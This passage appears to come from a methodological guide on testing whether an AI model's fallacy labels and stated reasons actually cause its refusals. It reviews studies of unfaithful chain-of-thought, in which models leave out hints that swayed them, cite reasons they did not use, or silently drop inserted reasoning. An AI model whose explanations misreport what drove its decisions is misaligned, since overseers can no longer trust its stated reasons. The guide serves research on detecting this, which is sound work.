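All five models are now old, and the size of the problem is uncertain even for them. On a different set of 1,360 cases in the same benchmark, where a surface association made a false claim tempting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the claim only 1.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst model, accepted it 17.3% of the time. Geng and colleagues don't reconcile these results with the table. The cases differ, and the scoring in the table may have been stricter about hedged answers. The finding is better evidence that models can name a flaw and ignore it than of how often they do.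 It also concerns endorsing a claim, which is a different decision from helping with an improper request.

Another result from the benchmark shows why the second check needs proper requests too. On 100 simpler cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones, so testing it only on invalid claims would have made it look like a very careful reasoner.

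### Studying only the replies that went wrong

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, looked for the same kind of disagreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two options. Before the question, they added a claim that experts, or a large majority of respondents, had chosen one of the options. The majority claim is the same sort of appeal as "everyone in my team does it".

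In one condition, the models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. Kim and Flanigan took 500 of these traces from cases where the model had answered correctly without the note and then switched to the wrong option the note favoured, and they used GPT-4o-mini to sort them. In 34.8% of the factual traces and 16.0% of the moral ones, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the answer contradicted it. In one trace, the model wrote that turning up the volume changes a sound's amplitude and not its frequency, rejected option B on that basis, and then answered B.

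Every trace in Kim and Flanigan's sample ends in a wrong answer, so the sample leaves out all the cases in which the model reasoned correctly and answered accordingly. Their figures therefore measure how often the reasoning was right when the model had given in. A tester of labels wants to know how often the model gives in when its reasoning is right, and calculating that rate would require the missing cases.

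The share of failures that follow correct reasoning can differ widely from the share of correctly reasoned cases that end in failure. Suppose a model gives in on 100 of 1,000 questions after reasoning correctly on 35 of them, and also reasons correctly on 800 of the other 900. It goes against its own correct reasoning in 35 of 835 cases, or 4%. Suppose instead that it gives in on 400 questions after reasoning correctly on 140 of them, and reasons correctly on 500 of the other 600. It then goes against its correct reasoning in 140 of 640 cases, or 22%. A study of the failures alone would report 35% in both cases and miss this difference.

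The selection also means that the lower figure for moral questions doesn't show that moral answers follow the reasoning more closely. In 81.6% of the moral traces, the note had affected the reasoning itself, so there was no correct conclusion for the answer to contradict. There is also a problem with calling these answers abandoned, because many of the models' "correct" first answers were probably luck. Before seeing any note, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time on average, about what guessing would achieve.

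Traces with contaminated reasoning are more worrying for a tester because the reasoning and the answer agree. One model produced the argument that staying up late to help a boss is commonly accepted at work and therefore morally acceptable, which was the answer the note favoured. Counting how often the reasoning and the answer agree can't show whether the reasoning led the model to its answer or the note produced both.

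Writing a reason first didn't protect the models either, although the prompt told them to ignore "irrelevant social noise". With strongly worded notes, it raised the rate at which they gave up correct moral answers from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the rate at which they corrected wrong ones from 36.8% to 51.0%. Shen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies by 7% to 13%, but slightly lowered it for appeals to authority. The effect of reasoning first seems to depend on the model and the type of argument.

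### Working through an agreement table

To avoid the selection problem, a tester should count every reply, including the ones in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a test set has 200 improper requests, each with a fallacious argument, and 100 proper requests, each with a sound argument of the same form. The model produces these results:

| Requests | Label | Number | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
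| Improper | Fallacy | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Improper | "None" | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Proper | Fallacy (30) or "none" (70) | 100 | 8 | 8% |

On the first check, the model names a fallacy in 60% of the fallacious arguments and 30% of the sound ones. If it refused every time it named a fallacy, it would refuse 30 proper requests.

On the second check, the label and the decision agree in 160 of the 200 improper requests. In 90 of these the model names a fallacy and refuses, and in 70 it answers "none" and helps. The model refuses 62.5 percentage points more often after naming a fallacy than after answering "none" (95% interval about 52 to 73 points), so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

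In 30 of the 40 disagreements, the model names a fallacy and helps anyway, as GPT-4o did with the chocolate claim. In the other ten, it writes "none" and refuses. A tester who counted only refusals would record those ten as successes, although the model failed to recognise the bad argument. These ten replies also show that the model can refuse an improper request without naming a fallacy. The same cause may have led it to refuse many of the other 90. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports a related separation between detecting harm and refusing to help inside models that read both images and text.

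A common cause could produce the entire gap. Suppose 100 of the improper requests are explicit ("word a claim for my private dinner") and 100 are subtle ("word a claim for dinner with some friends in the industry"). The model refuses every explicit request and helps with every subtle one, whatever label it has written. It also names fallacies more often when the request is explicit, perhaps because the message sounds more suspicious.

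| Improper requests | Fallacy label | Of these, refused | "None" label | Of these, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (100) | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle (100) | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| All (200) | 120 | 90 | 80 | 10 |

The bottom row matches the original results exactly, even though the label has no effect. Explicit requests make up 90 of the 120 requests with a fallacy label (75%) and 10 of the 80 with "none" (12.5%), and the two refusal rates equal those shares. A less clean split could give almost the same totals. This would happen if the model refused 95% of explicit requests and 5% of subtle ones, and named a fallacy in 93 of the explicit requests and 27 of the subtle ones.

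In the notation used earlier, the table gives

observed gap = E[*D* | *L* = fallacy] − E[*D* | *L* = none]

whereas the effect of the label is a difference between two do(*L*) terms for the same request. The observed gap compares different requests, which may differ in many ways besides their labels.

Something like this split is quite plausible, given how rarely the models in Meguimtsop and Acuna's study refused the most covertly worded requests.

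Agreement can also understate the label's effect. Suppose a model refuses 75% of explicit requests without naming any fallacy. On subtle requests it always names a fallacy, and doing so raises refusals from 10% to 75%. The table then shows a 75% refusal rate both after "none" and after a fallacy label, even though the label has a large effect on the subtle half of the requests.

The proper requests do allow one causal conclusion. In a pure causal chain, the same label should lead to the same refusal rate whatever the request. After a fallacy label, this model refuses 75% of improper requests but at most 27% of proper ones, the rate if all eight refused proper requests were among the 30 with a fallacy label. Something in the request other than the label must therefore be affecting the decision, which rules out the pure chain for this model and leaves either a common cause or full connection.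 The tester should confirm this with one named fallacy at a time, since "fallacy" here covers several labels that might have different effects.

In this example, a tester could expose the common cause by sorting the improper requests by how explicit they are, because the refusal rate within each group is the same for both labels. But a tester can only sort by features that someone has thought to record. Requests also differ in the sums involved, how honest the user seems, and whether they contain words that the model happened to become sensitive to in safety training. Any of these could affect both the label and the decision.

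## Taking the bad argument out of the request

If a model refuses partly because the user's argument is bad, it should refuse less often when the user gives no argument. A tester can check this by deleting "everyone in my team does it" from the dinner request, leaving the rest unchanged, and collecting new replies. If the model refuses as often as before, it didn't need the argument to refuse, even if it labelled the argument a fallacy.

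In the notation used earlier, the request *R* now has two parts, the act requested and the argument *A*. For a given act, the test estimates

effect of the argument = E[*D* | do(*A* = fallacious)] − E[*D* | do(*A* = none)]

A positive value means the argument makes the model refuse more often, as a fallacy label followed by a bare refusal implies, while a negative value means it makes the model more willing to help.

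A value of zero is harder to interpret, because the model might have two grounds for refusing, the private dinner and the bad argument, either of which would be enough. Deleting the argument would then change nothing, even though it had counted against the user. The test therefore works best on requests that the model refuses only some of the time when they come without an argument. If the model already refuses every time, adding the argument can't raise the refusal rate.

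### Six kinds of request

The full design uses improper and proper requests, each with a fallacious argument, a sound one or none.

| Argument | Improper: a claim for a private dinner | Proper: a claim for a train ticket to a client meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | "Everyone in my team does it, so it's fine." | "Everyone in my team does it, so it's fine." |
| Sound | "The form only takes 50 words, so keep it short." | "The travel policy covers client meetings, so I can claim this." |
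| None | The request alone | The request alone |

In the improper request, the sound argument can't show that the claim is acceptable, because that would make the request proper. It has to support something smaller, such as keeping the text short. In the proper request, all three versions should mention the travel policy, but only one should argue from it. Otherwise, when the tester removes the argument, they also remove the fact that makes the request proper.

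People who don't know which result the tester expects should check that the versions involve the same act, give the same facts and are equally explicit, and that each reads naturally. Some differences will remain, because an argument like "Everyone in my team does it" also suggests that the user thinks the claim needs defending, and removing the argument always removes that impression too.

Automatic editing makes these checks more important. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit questions about two people. The model often confused which answer referred to whom until the researchers renamed the pair "Person 1" and "Person 2". In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used one model to edit loan applications and another to filter out edits that changed more than they should.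 Some unlikely combinations still got through, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

### Comparing the edit with an irrelevant one

Almost any edit changes some of a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

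Larger edits change more answers. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when paraphrasing altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when paraphrasing altered 60%. So a control edit should be about as large as the edit being tested. In the dinner request, the tester could replace the argument with an irrelevant remark of the same length, such as "I'm writing this on my phone."

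Repeating the same question is not a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by more than the model's replies to the same question normally vary, but 12 of those effects were no longer significant when the edits were compared with paraphrases.

Counting changed decisions misses smaller shifts in the probability of refusal. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies from male to female, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. But gender swaps changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. If an open model answers "Reject" or "Proceed" in a one-word slot, a tester can read the probability of refusal directly. With a closed model, the tester may have to estimate it by collecting many replies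 to each version of the request.

### Influences that models leave out

Testers have mostly edited inputs to find influences that a model fails to mention. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a similar experiment. The researchers gave each model questions with and without a hint about the answer, then examined the cases in which it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a class of hints that included one about unauthorised access to the system, the figures were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average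 than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief. Anthropic cautions that the models could answer these multiple-choice questions without much reasoning, and that harder tasks might force them to reveal more.

Newer results vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly.

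The definition makes a particularly large difference for the hint that a Stanford professor believes a certain answer is correct, which is the hint that most resembles a rationalisation. The models acknowledged this hint 97.3% of the time under a scoring method that counted any chain of thought matching phrases such as "the professor said" and used a panel of models to judge the rest. The rate was 53.9% when a single model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A fallacy label can likewise mention the user's argument without presenting it as a reason for the decision, so a tester should record mentions and stated reasons separately.

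It also matters where the tester looks. By a rough keyword count, Young's models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, reports that the two diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A model could therefore discuss the user's argument at length in its reasoning and still write "none" in the reply. (Neither place shows when the model settled on the hinted answer, a question for which researchers can use probes.)

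Telling a model to ignore such influences may make the remaining ones harder to see. Luo and colleagues scored models on whether they admit a hint that changed their answer, with 1 meaning that they always do. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120. With an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, their scores fell to 0.019 and 0.

Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. Hint studies measure incompleteness by taking cases in which a hint changed the answer and counting how often the model mentions the hint. A tester who suspects that a fallacy label is post hoc has to start from cases in which the model cites the argument, then find out whether the argument changed the decision. A low rate of mentioned hints is weak evidence of unsoundness in those cases. The rate is more relevant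 to replies in which the model writes "none" and complies, because the argument may have persuaded the model without appearing in the label.

### Reasons that models cite without using

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error. They used a language model to list the concepts in each question, such as a person's age or income, and to write versions that removed or changed one concept at a time. They collected 50 replies to each version. A concept's causal effect is how much the answers shift when it changes, and its implied effect is how often the tested model's explanations cite it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across concepts.

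On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty is large (GPT-4o's score on the stereotype questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86), and all three models are old.

The closest case to a refusal is one of the stereotype questions. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered "Undetermined". The two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about income, the actions were just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help.

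The stated reason was therefore not enough to make the models decline. Mentioning income had made a difference, probably because safety training had taught them to avoid judging people by social group, but neither model's explanation cited income as a reason. GPT-4o's explanations for the bake-sale question always cited the men's actions, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. A model would be making the same kind of mistake if it refused the dinner claim because of the words "private dinner" and then named the argument as its reason.

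A tester can't apply this score to fallacy labels as is, because the score measures how much a concept changes the answers but not in which direction. Suppose a model names an argument as its reason for refusing, but the argument makes the model more likely to comply. The argument would have a large causal effect and a large implied effect, so the explanation would score as faithful.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does take direction into account. It tests systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a system answered "ineligible", the researchers extracted its stated reasons and had a language model edit the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied. A second model rejected edits that left a stated obstacle in place, added a new one or altered other relevant facts. The system then judged the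 edited record. A faithful system should have changed its verdict to "eligible".

| System | Model | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Two-step prompt that also lists the changes needed for eligibility | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Two-step prompt alone | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM, which assesses each criterion | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

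Even the best system kept its verdict in more than a third of cases after its stated reasons were removed. The exact rates are uncertain, because a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid. Yang and colleagues' warning also applies, since some verdicts might have changed after any edit of the same size.

The researchers' own system, VERDICT, translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical formulas. A solver then derives the decision and the smallest set of facts that would reverse it. Changing those facts in the formulas reverses the decision 100% of the time, but this follows from the design and is not an experimental result. The language model that writes the formulas can still misread the record.

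An edit that removes every obstacle to a patient's eligibility makes "eligible" the right verdict, but the model should still refuse the dinner request after an edit removes the bad argument, because the dinner is still private. If the model often complied once the argument was deleted, the label would look faithful, but the model would be helping with improper claims that users made without offering an excuse. A developer should prefer refusals that survive the deletion, provided the model gives the private dinner as its reason.

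### When the argument makes the model more compliant

The invented model from the agreement table refuses 100 of 200 improper requests that contain a fallacious argument. Suppose it refuses 124 of them when the tester deletes the arguments. The effect of the argument is then 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12, so including it lowers the refusal rate by 12 percentage points. In 90 of the original 100 refusals, the model named a fallacy first, which presents the argument as a reason to refuse, but on balance the argument made the model more likely to comply.

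Other versions of the requests help explain the fall in refusals. If the model refuses 122 requests when an irrelevant remark replaces the argument, the extra text explains very little of the fall. If it refuses only 103 when the user gives a sound reason for keeping the wording short, the flaw in the original argument hardly matters, because almost any reason makes the model more willing to help.

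The proper requests could show the opposite pattern. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 when they include a fallacious argument and 8 of 100 when they don't. In that case the argument does lead the model to refuse, but only in requests it should accept.

A tester should also count how many requests change in each direction. Arcuschin and colleagues do this with McNemar's test, which ignores requests where the decision stays the same. If *b* requests change to refusal when the argument is removed and *c* change to compliance, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). In the example, *b* − *c* must equal 24. With *b* = 24 and *c* = 0, the statistic is 24, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With *b* = 64 and *c* = 40, it is about 5.5, which is still significant at the usual 5% level.

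The second result, in which 64 requests were refused only without the argument and 40 only with it, could occur even if the argument had a uniform effect. Suppose the argument lowers the probability of refusal from 62% to 50% for every request. With one reply to each version, random variation alone would produce about 62 changes of the first kind and 38 of the second. To find out whether the argument has different effects on different requests, the tester needs many replies to each version.

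### Two opposite effects

The labels could still be faithful whenever they name a fallacy, even though the argument lowers the total number of refusals. The argument might make refusal less likely when the model misses the flaw and more likely when it detects the flaw.

To check this, the tester can group the requests by the label the model wrote when the argument was present. The table shows two possible sets of results, each with 124 refusals when the argument is removed.

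| Label with the argument present | Requests | Refused with the argument | Refused without it, if the reply is right | Refused without it, if the argument only persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy | 120 | 90 | 78 | 97 |
| "None" | 80 | 10 | 46 | 27 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 124 | 124 |

If the defender is right, the argument raises refusals from 78 to 90 where the model names the fallacy and lowers them from 46 to 10 where it doesn't. In the last column, which uses the explicit and subtle requests from the previous section, the model refuses every explicit request with or without the argument, but adding the argument stops it from refusing 24 subtle ones. Refusals fall whether or not the model names the fallacy, so the argument is not a reason for refusal in either case.

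Grouping by label can create the defender's pattern by accident, because the label and the decision come from the same reply. Chance wording early in a reply might make the model more likely both to name a fallacy and to refuse. The group with fallacy labels would then contain extra refusals even if the argument had no effect. To avoid this, a tester can sort the requests by how often they receive a fallacy label in one batch of replies, then measure refusals with and without the argument in a fresh batch.

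### The label changes along with the argument

Even if deleting the argument reliably stopped the model from refusing, that would not show that writing the label affects the decision. Deleting the argument usually changes the label to "none", but it also removes the argument's other effects on the model. The argument could therefore cause both the label and the refusal separately.

The test can also miss a label that affects the decision. Suppose a model writes "appeal to common practice" in response to every request, with or without an argument, and refuses because it wrote those words. Deleting the argument changes neither the label nor the decision, so the measured effect is zero even though the label causes every refusal. Only editing the label itself would reveal its effect.

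## Deleting, replacing and swapping the label

A tester can measure the label's own effect by keeping the request the same, changing the label, and letting the model decide again. If the model refuses more often after "appeal to common practice" than after "none", the difference can't come from the request, which is the same both times.

The test estimates

effect of the label = P(refuse | label set to a fallacy) − P(refuse | label set to "none")

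As with do(*L* = *l*) earlier, "set to" means that the tester chooses the label.

### The procedure

1. Collect a reply to each request, with the label between its own tags and the decision ("Reject" or "Proceed") in a later slot.
2. Cut the reply immediately after the label, so that nothing of the original decision remains.
3. Put the new label between the same tags.
4. Let the model continue from there, with the same instructions and settings as before.
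5. Classify the new decision by the same rule as the original one, without looking at which label came before it.

The tester should also run these steps with the model's own label put back unchanged. A model that samples its words may refuse on one run and comply on the next, even with the same text. A tester who compared the edited replies only with the originals would mistake that variation for an effect of the edit.

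If the tester leaves the model's chain of thought on, they also have to edit it to match the new label. Otherwise the label "none" may follow three paragraphs on why the argument is bad.

The result may also depend on what the model can write between the label and the decision. A test that asks for the decision right after the label measures the label's immediate effect. Letting the model write a few sentences first is closer to normal use, but the model can then name the fallacy again and undo the edit. Running both versions shows how often that happens.

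### What each edit isolates

| Edit | Example for the dinner request | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Own label put back | "Appeal to common practice" | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Deletion | Empty tags | Having a label at all |
| "None" | "None" | Naming a fallacy as opposed to denying that there is one |
| Another fallacy | "Slippery slope" | The particular fallacy named |
| Paraphrase | "Argues from what colleagues do" | The wording, with the meaning unchanged |
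| Neutral filler | "Message of two sentences" | The label's content, apart from the extra text |
| Label from another request | "Appeal to authority", written about a medical request | The match between label and request |

Deleting the label removes its content, its length and part of the expected format all at once. If the instructions still ask for a label, the model may also write a new one after the empty tags. Replacing the label with "none" keeps the format intact, but "none" is itself a claim, and it is false whenever the argument is fallacious. It could therefore make the model more willing to help than it would be with no label.

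Neutral filler helps to separate these effects because it contains no claim about the argument. The filler should be a complete phrase about as long as the label, since an incomplete phrase can affect decisions by itself, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment.

A paraphrase controls for the effect of editing itself, as it did for edits to the request. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) includes such edits, called placebos, in its tests on arithmetic, logic and graph problems.

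Swapping in another fallacy tests whether the particular name matters. If the model refuses just as often after "slippery slope" as after the correct label, "appeal to common practice", then its decision depends at most on having named some fallacy. A reader would be wrong to take the correct label as the specific reason for the refusal.

Labels taken from other requests have a natural style because the model wrote them itself. A tester can also shuffle the labels across the whole test set, which keeps the share of fallacy labels the same but means they no longer match the requests. If the labels drive the decisions, refusals will move with them to the new requests, but if a common cause produced both, the model will still refuse the same requests as before.

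### Truncated and corrupted chains of thought

Testers first applied most of these edits to chains of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains had four sentences on average. The researchers then made four kinds of change:

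- They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked for the answer.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and let the original model carry on from there.
- They had a model paraphrase the beginning of the chain without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

On three sets of science questions, having the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain of thought, while its accuracy on AQuA rose from 28% without one to 43% with one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on its reasoning for tasks it did poorly on otherwise. By the same logic, a model should need a fallacy label least when the request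 is blatantly improper.

A chain of thought can also change decisions without improving them much. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the chain of thought, but its accuracy rose by only one point.

The dots gave no gain in accuracy, and the paraphrases left accuracy about the same, so neither the extra text nor its exact wording explained why chains of thought helped. The researchers paraphrased only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always contained the answer, and a model that has just read its answer will repeat it. Similarly, if a label includes a verdict, the model will repeat the verdict.

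This model is old, and none of its tasks involved refusing. Lanham and colleagues say that each test can rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but that none is conclusive alone.

### Edited checklists, queries and traces

Researchers often can't tell which answer should follow from an edited chain of thought. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate text into a decision. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements about it true or false, and the grade is the number marked true.

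In one published example, Qwen3-8B marks seven statements true and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change one "true" to "false" and start the model's reply with the edited checklist, stopping just before the grade. The question and the student's answer stay in the prompt. The model now writes 6, as the rule requires.

The other three tasks work the same way. The model checks a claim by answering a list of yes-or-no questions, checks a statement about a table by writing a query, or predicts a short program's output by tracing its variables. The researchers ran all four tasks on 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

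For item *i*, let *m* be the text the model wrote, *y* its decision, and *C* the rule. An asterisk marks the edited text and the decision that follows it. Somov and colleagues report two rates:

self-consistency = share of items with *yᵢ* = *C*(*mᵢ*)

strong faithfulness = share of items with *yᵢ* = *C*(*mᵢ*) and *yᵢ** = *C*(*mᵢ**)

Self-consistency is a form of agreement, so a model can be self-consistent even if it reaches the decision some other way. Strong faithfulness also requires the decision to follow the edit. On three of the four tasks, the strong faithfulness rate was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the self-consistency rate. The gap was smaller for statements about tables, partly because self-consistency was low there. The table gives both rates for the largest Llama and Qwen models in the study.

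| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, self-consistency | Llama-3.1-70B, strong faithfulness | Qwen3-235B, self-consistency | Qwen3-235B, strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Statements about tables | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Program output | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

Qwen3-235B followed edited checklists fairly well when grading but almost never followed edited program traces. A grade depends on adding up the checklist, whereas a model that is good at code can work out a program's output from the program itself. The expense request is like the program because the words "private dinner" remain after the edit, and the model can decide from them without using the label.

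The gaps nearly disappeared in most cases when an external tool applied the rule, so ignored edits don't explain all of them. Some models were probably just bad at applying the rule themselves. The two rates also don't transfer directly to fallacy labels, because no rule turns a fallacy into a refusal. A tester has to estimate the change in the refusal rate instead.

### Why errors spread more easily than corrections

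Somov and colleagues put an error into the model's checklist when it was right and replaced the checklist with the correct one when it was wrong. The models generally followed the errors more readily than the corrections, although the difference was small in fact-checking.

The researchers attribute the response partly to whether the model can also reach an answer directly from the input. A model that has misread the student's answer can repeat the misreading and give the same wrong grade, even with a corrected checklist. This can only be part of the explanation, because the input should also help a model resist an inserted error.

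The comparison also involves different items. Models probably write wrong checklists mostly for harder items, and they may also be worse at deriving a decision from any checklist on those items. Pan and Pan found a similar pattern in arithmetic. GLM-5.3 followed edits 7.4 points more often on problems it had originally answered correctly than across all 1,000 problems, and three other models showed gaps in the same direction. The number of operations in a problem, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of the GLM-5.3 gap.

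A tester can replace the fallacy a model named with "none", or replace the model's "none" with a fallacy. The two changes may have different effects, so the tester should report them separately as well as together.

### Inserting a flawed line of reasoning

In Somov and colleagues' tests, the model wrote nothing after the edit except its decision. With more room, it might argue against the inserted text or quietly drop it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, set two conditions that take this into account:

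- **Consistency:** the model's reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or the model identifies the flaw that made it change its mind. This has to hold both before and after the edit.
- **Causal influence:** after the edit, the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer differs from the original.

The researchers used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed line of reasoning towards a particular wrong answer. The researchers inserted this text as the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the inserted reasoning opposed the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the insertion had any effect.

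Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of the cases failed at least one of the two conditions. The share that passed both ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Model size did not reliably predict this share, as gpt-oss-120b (27.5%) did worse than gpt-oss-20b (32.1%).

Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared only after the edit. Before the edit, Qwen3-32B was consistent in 99% of cases and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 93%, but they met both conditions in only 73% and 56%, respectively. One common failure is a silent correction, in which a model abandons the flawed reasoning without pointing out the flaw. If a model does this with an inserted label, the reply may contain the label "none" followed by a refusal, with no explanation linking them.

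A model can fail the condition for causal influence by sensibly correcting a false label. Suppose a tester inserts "none", and the model writes, "On reflection, this is an appeal to common practice", and refuses as before. The model has openly rejected the false label, but it fails because its conclusion hasn't changed. Testers should count open corrections separately.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the share that met both conditions from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. They suspect that the rewards favoured correct answers in the right format whether or not the reasoning was coherent. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers two model families, but it is a good reason to repeat a label test after each round of training.

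### When the tester can't edit a reply midway

For all these experiments, the tester needs to control the start of the model's reply. If a provider doesn't allow this, the tester can use the two-call format and make every edit in the second prompt, which contains the request, the label and an instruction to decide.

The model's own label has to go through the second call too. Otherwise the tester would be comparing decisions made in one call with decisions made in two, and the change of format could raise or lower refusals by itself.

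A model may give text in its prompt more or less weight than its own half-finished reply. Han and colleagues tried a three-message version on two closed models, using maths problems. A user message stated the problem, a message attributed to the model contained the flawed reasoning, and another user message asked the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met both conditions in 86.7% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 13.3%.

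GPT-5.1 scored so low largely because it often treated the inserted reasoning as the user's and criticised it. The model was right about the errors, but the test no longer measured how it uses its own reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore left both results out of their main comparison. A two-call test of fallacy labels could likewise make two models look very different only because one attributes the label to someone else.

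A tester can estimate the size of this problem by running an open model in both formats and comparing the effects. A large difference would be a warning against relying on the two-call result alone, although the comparison won't show how a closed model treats the inserted label.

### Working through the numbers

The invented model from the agreement table refused 100 of 200 improper requests, and it refused 62.5 percentage points more often after naming a fallacy than after writing "none". Suppose the tester sets the label on all 200 requests. In the fallacy condition, the tester keeps any fallacy the model named and replaces each "none" with the correct fallacy.

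| Label the model originally wrote | Requests | Refused with a fallacy label | Refused with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy | 120 | 90 | 80 |
| "None" | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The effect of the label is 110/200 − 90/200 = 0.10, or 10 points. The label does affect decisions, but by far less than the agreement table seemed to suggest. The 62.5-point gap divides into two parts:

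0.625 = (90/120 − 80/120) + (80/120 − 10/80) = 0.083 + 0.542

The 8.3 points are the label's effect on the 120 requests where the model named a fallacy. The other 54.2 points remain when every request has the same label, "none", because the model was more likely to refuse those 120 requests anyway.

A tester can report the effect on all 200 requests (10 points) or only on the 120 where the model named a fallacy (8.3 points). The larger figure measures how much naming a fallacy changes refusals across the test set, and the smaller one measures how much the model's actual fallacy labels contribute. The gap can be much larger than it is here. Pan and Pan show that restricting a sample this way shifts the result whenever the tendency to follow an edit is related to the reason for inclusion. They advise using every item when the outcome is available for all of them, and stating which items a score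 covers.

Among the 120 requests, replacing the model's own label with "none" lowers refusals from 90 to 80, a drop that could be due to chance. Suppose 14 decisions change from refusal to compliance, four change the other way, and 102 stay the same. If the edit had no effect, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would be about 0.03. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, which is more reliable than the formula given earlier when few decisions change. The 95% interval for the 8.3-point effect runs from roughly 2 to 15 points, so the test gives fairly good evidence of an effect but doesn't estimate its size precisely.

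With neutral filler in place of the label, the model refuses 84 of the 120 requests, six fewer than with its own label and four more than with "none". These differences are too small to support the simplest reading, which is that naming the fallacy adds 5 points to the refusal rate and falsely claiming there is none lowers it by 3.3. If the six-refusal difference consisted of 11 changes one way and five the other, the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.21. With changes in the same proportions, a tester would need about 420 such requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

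### Separating the argument's two effects

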